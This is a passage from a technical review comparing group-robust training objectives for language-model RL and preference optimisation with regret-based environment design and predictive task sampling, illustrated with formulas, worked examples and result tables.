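Panaganti and colleagues' other method, Rollout-GDRO, uses the same ten groups but changes how many answers the model samples per prompt. A group can get between 2 and 12 answers per prompt, as long as the average over the batch stays at 4. If $\hat{q}_b$ is the group's share of the batch and $\hat{J}_b(n_b)$ is its negative loss with $n_b$ answers per prompt, the allocation problem is

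$$\max_{n_1,\dots,n_B}\ \sum_b \hat{q}_b\, \hat{J}_b(n_b) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_b \hat{q}_b\, n_b = 4$$

To solve it, the algorithm charges a price μ for each answer, so a group that uses *n* answers has a cost of $-\hat{J}_b(n) + \mu n$. It learns from experience which numbers of answers have low costs, then picks a combination that meets the budget exactly. The price changes by

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \alpha_\mu(\hat{n} - 4)$$

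where $\hat{n}$ is the average number of answers used. Although Panaganti and colleagues call this an adversary, it allocates answers to help the model rather than to expose its worst group.

Their theoretical argument concerns noise in the gradient. If $v_b$ measures how noisy a single answer's gradient is in group *b*, the allocation that minimises total noise is

$$n_b = 4 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j \hat{q}_j \sqrt{v_j}}$$

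For two equally common groups with $v_b$ of 9 and 1, this gives 6 and 2 answers per prompt, and the total noise falls from 1.25 with equal allocation to 1. This result motivates Rollout-GDRO but doesn't prove that it finds such an allocation, because the algorithm receives the GRPO loss, which is ambiguous as discussed above, instead of a measurement of noise. Noise estimated from the training logs was 23% to 37% lower with Rollout-GDRO than with equal allocation.

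Extra answers can also help in a way that reweighting cannot, by making it more likely that a rarely solved prompt produces a gradient.

Panaganti and colleagues report that the 4B model at one point used over 80% of its budget on groups that made up less than 20% of the data. This is impossible under their limits, because with a maximum of 12 answers per prompt and an average of 4, 20% of the prompts could use at most 60% of the budget. The figure may describe answers per prompt without accounting for each group's size.

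### Higher averages, with little evidence about the worst group

Both methods trained Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The evaluation used six mathematics and science benchmarks. The table gives pass@8 and the gain over GRPO in percentage points.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% (+4.9) | 56.1% (+5.4) |
| 4B | 56.3% | 63.7% (+7.4) | 62.3% (+6.0) |
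| 8B | 62.0% | 67.6% (+5.6) | 67.8% (+5.7) |

Panaganti and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 9% to 13%. They took each run's results at its peak, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat. The gains are consistent across model sizes, and average accuracy per answer rose on every benchmark, though by only 1 to 3 points on the hardest, the AIME mathematics competition.

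These results are averages over each benchmark. The only worst-group figures come from a small study of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH dataset, where the worst group's accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The earlier form concentrated on about 12 groups and Prompt-GDRO on about 24, which suggests that smoothing the scores helped avoid a collapse.

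There is therefore better evidence that Multi-Task GRPO improves performance on the worst group, while there is good evidence that Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO raise overall performance. Their scores aren't directly comparable because the models, training data and measures differ.

Multi-Task GRPO can protect a rare task only if the developer names it, and a task's average can still hide a weak subtopic. Prompt-GDRO can detect difficult prompts that nobody has labelled. But if the model solves a rare topic's prompts about half the time, they share a group with all other prompts it solves that often, so the topic gets no protection of its own.

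### When the groups are people

Worst-group training can also address disagreement between users. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. This method is also abbreviated to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the GRPO introduced in *DeepSeekMath*.

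For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO computes a margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The loss is log(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>), which falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly. Unlike the GRPO loss, it does measure how well the model fits a group, so the ambiguity doesn't arise. The robust version minimises the highest average loss over the groups and updates their weights much as group DRO does. It corrects for group size, so a small group isn't neglected merely because it has few examples.

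Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and the rest prefer answer B. Ordinary DPO would learn a margin that gives the majority a loss of 0.22 and the minority a loss of 1.61. Worst-group training without group labels in the prompt would make the model favor neither answer, with a loss of 0.69 for everyone. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues add the group to the prompt, which lets the model answer each group differently. Unlike ordinary group DRO, this requires knowing the user's group when the model answers.

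One experiment tested worst-group training on Gemma-2B, using survey questions about politics, religion and other topics answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The loss was a squared version of DPO's. For each country, the most common answer counted as preferred and a random alternative as rejected. Over five runs, worst-group training improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gaps between groups.

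Egypt and Japan apparently had the worst initial accuracy but were not the smallest groups, so correcting for group size alone would not have identified them. The experiment treats each country as having a single view, so it can't show whether the model serves people who disagree with their country's majority. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

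### Later work on disagreement and noisy preferences

Group weights don't protect against changes within a group. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, add two further adversaries to DPO. One slightly alters the model's internal representation of each prompt, to imitate a shift in what people ask. The other flips a share ρ of the preference labels. Flipping a label changes the loss from log(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>) to log(1 + e<sup>m</sup>), a difference of exactly *m*, so for a positive margin the worst-case loss is

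$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \rho\, m$$

The added term discourages the model from becoming too confident in labels that might be wrong. Jian and Yang report that their method performs comparably to or better than other robust versions of DPO under several kinds of shift. Their theory assumes a simplified class of models, and its error bound depends on the size of the smallest group.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards only against errors in the estimated preferences, without using named groups. It argues that more data is unlikely to settle what people prefer, because human preferences are themselves uncertain.

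*DARC* (2026) applies the protection when the model produces an answer instead of during training, so a developer can use it without retraining the model. It scores possible answers by their average rating and by how much people disagree about them. This score comes from the same kind of worst-case calculation as the standard-deviation penalty of Zhou and colleagues.

Robust preference training has drawbacks as well. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that labels can be systematically wrong and that a cautious objective can make the model less useful on average. It also warns that a method protects only against the shifts its adversary can represent.

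### Robust only within the training mixture

The same restriction applies to reasoning tasks. Ramesh and colleagues state that Multi-Task GRPO aims for robustness within its training mixture, and they leave other tasks to future work. A model trained on Countdown, Zebra and ARC has no guarantee on a fourth kind of puzzle, even if its worst score on those three is high. The method also relies on rewards that a program can check, so a checker that rejects correct answers would lower its task's score and cause the method to give that task more weight.

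Panaganti and colleagues likewise did not set out to improve performance under distribution shift, and they suggest testing whether a curriculum learned on one mixture of problems transfers to another. Their benchmarks contain problems absent from the training set, but most are still mathematics. Changing the weights or the number of answers can't introduce a kind of problem that the training pool lacks. Doing so would require new tasks, such as those from generated environments.

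## How do generated environments and group-robust objectives compare?

In both environment design and group-robust training, an adversary chooses what the learner trains on. The two methods differ in which distributions the adversary may choose and how it scores the learner.

### One game, two sets of choices

The same formula describes both methods:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[s(\pi, \theta)\right]$$

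Here Λ is a distribution of training levels, $s(\pi,\theta)$ is the score that the adversary tries to raise, such as regret or loss, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of distributions it may choose from. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues define minimax regret, the score is regret and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution over the design space. In group-robust training, each group *g* has a fixed distribution of tasks $P_g$, and the adversary chooses only the weights *q*:

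$$\mathcal{Q}_{\text{groups}} = \left\{\sum_g q_g P_g\ :\ q \in \Delta_m\right\}$$

An environment designer can mix the three maze levels from the first section, A, B and C, in any proportions. If B and C form one group in which B makes up 80%, the group adversary controls only the weight on that group. It can choose 50% A, 40% B and 10% C, but it can never train the student on C alone. If every level is its own group, both adversaries have the same choices, and any remaining difference comes from the score.

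With the same levels and the same score, a group adversary is never stronger than an environment designer. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for returns. Any policy's return on its worst group is at least as high as its return on its worst task, because a group's return is an average and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value. A policy may therefore do well on its worst group only because the adversary had few options.

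| | Regret-based environment design | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Specified in advance | A way to generate or edit levels, and a reward that is correct on all of them | Groups, or a rule for forming them, and data from each group |
| Can new tasks appear? | Yes, anywhere in the design space | No, only the weights on existing tasks change |
| What the adversary scores | Estimated regret | Usually loss, sometimes reward or excess loss |
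| What the guarantee covers | Any mix of levels in the design space | Any mix of the groups, if the tasks within each group keep their proportions |
| Extra computation | Playing levels just to score them, and in PAIRED training two more networks | Little for the weights, more if each group needs its own reference model |
| Typical failure | Wrong regret estimates, or regret that training cannot reduce | Weight stuck on a hard group, or a weakness hidden in a group's average |

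Both guarantees hold only if training comes close to the solution of the game.

### How the grouping decides which policy wins

On levels A, B and C, policy 1 had returns of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.05, policy 2 had 0.85, 0.8 and 0, and policy 3 had 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. B made up 8% of training and C 2%, so if the two form one group, their weights within it are 0.8 and 0.2. Policy 2 then averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64 on that group, compared with 0.25 for policy 1 and 0.34 for policy 3. Each policy's return on A is higher than its average on this group, so these averages are the worst-group returns, and policy 2 has the highest.

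If each level is its own group, the worst-group returns are 0.05, 0 and 0.1, and policy 3 wins, even though the levels and policies are unchanged. The table gives the result for each of the five ways to group three levels, first with return as the score and then with regret. A group's regret is the average regret of its levels, weighted by their training shares.

| Groups | Worst-group return, policies 1 / 2 / 3 | Selected by return | Worst-group regret, policies 1 / 2 / 3 | Selected by regret |
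|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels together | 0.93 / 0.83 / 0.39 | Policy 1 | 0.06 / 0.15 / 0.59 | Policy 1 |
| A, and B with C | 0.25 / 0.64 / 0.34 | Policy 2 | 0.57 / 0.18 / 0.60 | Policy 2 |
| B, and A with C | 0.30 / 0.80 / 0.39 | Policy 2 | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.60 | Policy 2 |
| C, and A with B | 0.05 / 0 / 0.10 | Policy 3 | 0.06 / 0.15 / 0.60 | Policy 1 |
| Each level separate | 0.05 / 0 / 0.10 | Policy 3 | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.60 | Policy 2 |

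Putting level C in its own group always changes which policy is chosen by return, because no policy can earn more than 0.1 on C, so C becomes every policy's worst group. The choice by regret always stays the same, because no policy can lose more than 0.1 on C. Whether the developer separates out a level that is simply hard therefore matters much less when policies are scored by regret.

Regret corrects for hard groups, but it still depends on how the developer chooses the groups, because averaging within a group can hide a weakness. When A and B share a group, policy 1 scores better on regret even though its regret on B is 0.7. B makes up only about 8% of that group, so the group's average regret is just 0.06.

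Minimax excess risk applies the same correction to groups of data. The score that Ramesh and colleagues use in Multi-Task GRPO lacks this correction, so a hard task on which the model can no longer improve would keep gaining weight.

### What each method can do about a shift

Sometimes deployment changes only the proportions of known groups. For example, an airline's assistant might get far more refund requests during a strike than it did in training. Group-robust training is designed for this case and needs only one running score per group. Environment design can also handle it if the design space contains those requests, but it has to score individual levels to find the ones where the policy does poorly.

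Group weights are much less useful against a rare kind of level that nobody has labelled. As with domain randomization, a policy can fail every such level with hardly any change in its average performance on the group, so the adversary gains little by raising the group's weight. Even with a weight of 1 on the whole group, these levels would be as rare in training as they are in the group. Robust replay can keep such a level and return to it many times, and ACCEL can build variations on it. Both depend on a regret estimate that scores the level as useful, and ACCEL's estimate failed to do so in the keys and chests environment.

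If a situation lies outside both the design space and the groups, neither adversary can train the student on it. A policy may still handle it, as the car-racing agents handled Formula One circuits, but the developer has to test the policy to find out.

The design space and the groups can contain different situations. A developer can put recorded conversations with real customers in a group even if no generator could produce them, and a generator can build levels that no dataset contains.

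### An adversary that reshapes the task distribution

Some methods give the adversary more freedom than reweighting groups does, but less than searching a whole design space. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes each task by a few numbers, such as the mass and length of a pendulum, and lets an adversary learn a probability distribution over them. The method limits how far the adversary can move from the original distribution.

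Their learner uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting parameters that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary generates a batch of tasks.
2. The learner adapts to each task using a few examples, and the algorithm measures its loss on further examples.
3. The algorithm updates the learner's starting parameters to lower that loss.
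4. At regular intervals, it updates the adversary to make tasks with high loss more likely.

Writing *w* for the learner's parameters, $p_0$ for the original distribution and $p_\phi$ for the adversary's, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_\phi}\left[L(\theta; w)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\phi) \le \delta$$

This divergence becomes infinite if the adversary gives zero probability to tasks that originally had positive probability, so the adversary can't drop any kind of task completely. In practice, the algorithm replaces the limit on the divergence with a penalty, which amounts to adding $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_0}[\ln p_\phi(\theta)]$ to the adversary's payoff.

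Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, with a loss of 0.2, and 10% are hard, with a loss of 0.8. If the losses stayed fixed, an adversary with no penalty (λ = 0) would generate only hard tasks. With λ = 0.2, 71% of its tasks would be hard, and with λ = 1, only 19%.

In an experiment on fitting sine curves without the penalty (λ = 0), the adversary covered only a narrow band of amplitudes and phases, and the learner then did very badly on the original distribution. Larger values of λ reduced this problem. With the penalty, the learned distribution also showed which tasks were hard, such as sine curves with large amplitudes. Wang, Lv and colleagues warn that the adversary may still miss other difficult combinations.

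They compared their method with a version of MAML trained by group DRO. The table gives the mean squared error on the worst half of tasks, averaged over five runs, when the original distribution was uniform. In the two pendulum tasks, the learner had to predict how a system with unknown masses or lengths would move.

| Task | Original distribution, group DRO | Original distribution, learned adversary | Adversary's distribution, group DRO | Adversary's distribution, learned adversary |
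|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curves | 0.816 | 0.782 | 0.826 | 0.671 |
| Double pendulum (Acrobot) | 0.322 | 0.298 | 0.333 | 0.306 |
| Single pendulum | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.826 | 0.778 |

The learned adversary's advantage is 2% to 7% on the original distribution and 6% to 19% on the adversary's own distribution. Testing on the adversary's distribution favours the method, because its learner trained against that adversary. The original distribution gives a fairer comparison, but the gains there on the sine curves and the single pendulum are about as large as the variation between runs. When the starting point was a normal distribution, a CVaR method did slightly better than both methods on the original distribution in two of the three tasks.

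Wang, Lv and colleagues also report an advantage in two reinforcement learning tasks, in which a point robot and a simulated four-legged robot had to reach varying positions. Each of these results comes from four runs.

The method needs numbers that describe each task. These are available for a pendulum, but the researchers note that they may not be for tasks such as classifying images from a few examples. The method also scores tasks by loss, so an impossible task can score as highly as a useful one.

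### Predicting which tasks are hard

Finding hard tasks usually means trying them. To train on the worst half of a sample, an algorithm has to evaluate twice as many tasks as it uses. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, avoid the extra evaluations by training a small network to predict the learner's loss from the numbers that describe a task. Each round works as follows:

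1. The algorithm trains the predictor on the latest batch of tasks and the losses that the learner had on them.
2. It draws a larger pool of candidate tasks at random, and the predictor gives each one an expected loss *m* and an uncertainty σ.
3. It selects the tasks with the highest $\gamma_0 m + \gamma_1 \sigma$ and trains the learner on those.

The weights γ<sub>0</sub> and γ<sub>1</sub> balance difficulty against uncertainty. If both are 1, a task with an expected loss of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.3 scores 0.9, while a task with an expected loss of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 0.85. The learner therefore also tries tasks whose predicted loss is uncertain.

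Unlike a group weight, a prediction can single out a task that the learner has never tried. The predictions only need to rank tasks roughly correctly. In the sine-curve experiment, the correlation between predicted and actual losses stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, and in a lunar lander task it settled near 0.3. Using a larger pool of tasks helped up to a point, but a pool eight times the size of the training batch made the results worse, probably because the algorithm kept choosing tasks from the same small region.

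Scoring tasks by loss worked poorly on the lunar lander. Tasks differed in the strength of the main engine, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that some were unsolvable. Group DRO and a method that trained on the worst half of each sample had the lowest returns, both on average and on the worst 10% of tasks. Predictive sampling had the highest returns on both measures, which the researchers attribute to its uncertainty term keeping training from concentrating on a few unsolvable tasks.

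Further tests used engine strengths of 1 to 4 and 20 to 23, outside the landers' training range of 4 to 20. Every method performed poorly on the hard tasks in these new ranges, although predictive sampling did best.

### Predicting one update ahead

Each training update changes the policy, so a prediction based on past losses is always slightly out of date. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an update can make the harder of two tasks the easier one. The paper proves a bound on the prediction error that includes a term proportional to the learning rate η, and collecting more data does not shrink this term.

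The predictor learns to predict each round's losses from the previous round's tasks and losses. When the algorithm selects new tasks, the predictor uses the latest round to estimate the losses after the coming update. The delay then contributes an error proportional to η², so halving the learning rate η cuts that part of the error to a quarter instead of a half. This holds only to the extent that the predictor has learned how losses change, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

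The algorithm also reuses the last three rounds, giving older ones less weight. On the lunar lander, the original method still performed worse when given the same reuse, and a simpler network with the look-ahead still beat the original. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from looking ahead.

Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a language model, training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. Accuracy on the harder test set was 55.7%, compared with 51.1% for random sampling and 53.8% for the best alternative prompt selection method. Here the algorithm chose prompts with a predicted success rate near a target, typically about one half, instead of the hardest prompts. It therefore resembles selection by learnability more than worst-case training, and they did not report results for the worst prompts.

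### Group DRO against predictive sampling

In their control experiments, Wen and colleagues compared group DRO with predictive sampling on the same tasks, with the same number of tasks in each training batch. The table gives the average return on the worst 10% of tasks over ten runs, with standard errors. The policy can adapt to each new task before the test in the first three sets of tasks, but not in the last two.

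| Task | Random sampling | Group DRO | Predictive sampling | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, varying speed | −209.9 ± 7.6 | −206.4 ± 8.0 | −184.0 ± 8.3 | −180.2 ± 6.4 |
| Walker, varying speed | −34.2 ± 20.7 | −42.8 ± 16.6 | −27.9 ± 19.1 | −1.5 ± 7.2 |
| Robot arm, varying target | −31.1 ± 5.4 | −30.7 ± 6.1 | −33.2 ± 8.0 | −27.8 ± 3.8 |
| Lunar lander | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 93.7 ± 38.0 | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 265.8 ± 2.1 |
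| Ergo-Reacher robot arm | 70.1 ± 1.4 | 70.2 ± 1.7 | 75.7 ± 1.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 |

Group DRO did not clearly improve on random sampling in any of the five tasks, and on the lunar lander its return was about half that of random sampling. Predictive sampling with look-ahead had a higher return than group DRO in all five tasks, although the difference on the first robot arm is within the error. The methods took similar amounts of time. On the walker, group DRO took 3% longer than random sampling, and predictive sampling took 7% longer, or 8% with look-ahead.

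This is the best available evidence that choosing individual tasks can protect worst-case performance better than weighting groups. However, each task here varies along a few smooth numerical dimensions, which makes losses easy to predict and leaves group DRO without natural groups. A different grouping could also change group DRO's results, as it did for the three policies. Qi Wang of Tsinghua University is an author of all three papers, so replication by another team would strengthen the evidence.

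None of the three papers tests PAIRED, robust replay or ACCEL. Wang, Lv and colleagues mention PAIRED and ACCEL as related methods for adapting the mix of training tasks, but chose baselines that use other risk criteria because their own setup limits the shift and uses the numbers that describe each task. The results therefore provide little evidence about how regret-based environment design would compare with group DRO.

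### An experiment that would compare them directly

The cheese mazes would be a good place to test this, because an algorithm can calculate the exact regret of any policy there. Four versions of training would separate the two differences between the methods:

| | Score is return | Score is regret |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary weights groups | Group DRO | Minimax excess risk |
| Adversary picks levels | Return-minimising replay | Robust replay |

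All four versions would use the same student, the same random generator and the same total number of simulator steps, including steps used only for scoring. A fifth version would sample every group equally often with no adversary, since equal sampling alone may be enough when the groups are well chosen.

The experiment would then group the mazes in two ways, by whether the cheese is in the corner and by number of walls, which has nothing to do with the mistake. The tests would use mazes in changed proportions, the worst 1% of levels, and mazes with a feature the generator cannot produce, such as sliding doors.

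If weighting groups works as well as picking levels when the grouping is right, a developer who already knows the weak spot doesn't need to search for it. If picking levels still works better with the right grouping, the search must be finding weaknesses within the groups. The regret column matters for developers who can't generate new tasks. If most of the gain comes from scoring by regret, they could get it from a fixed dataset by estimating the lowest achievable loss for each group.

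A version of the experiment for language models could use RLVE's 400 environments, which provide both named groups and a generator. Exact regret would not be available there, so the experiment would also have to test how well each method works with estimated regret.
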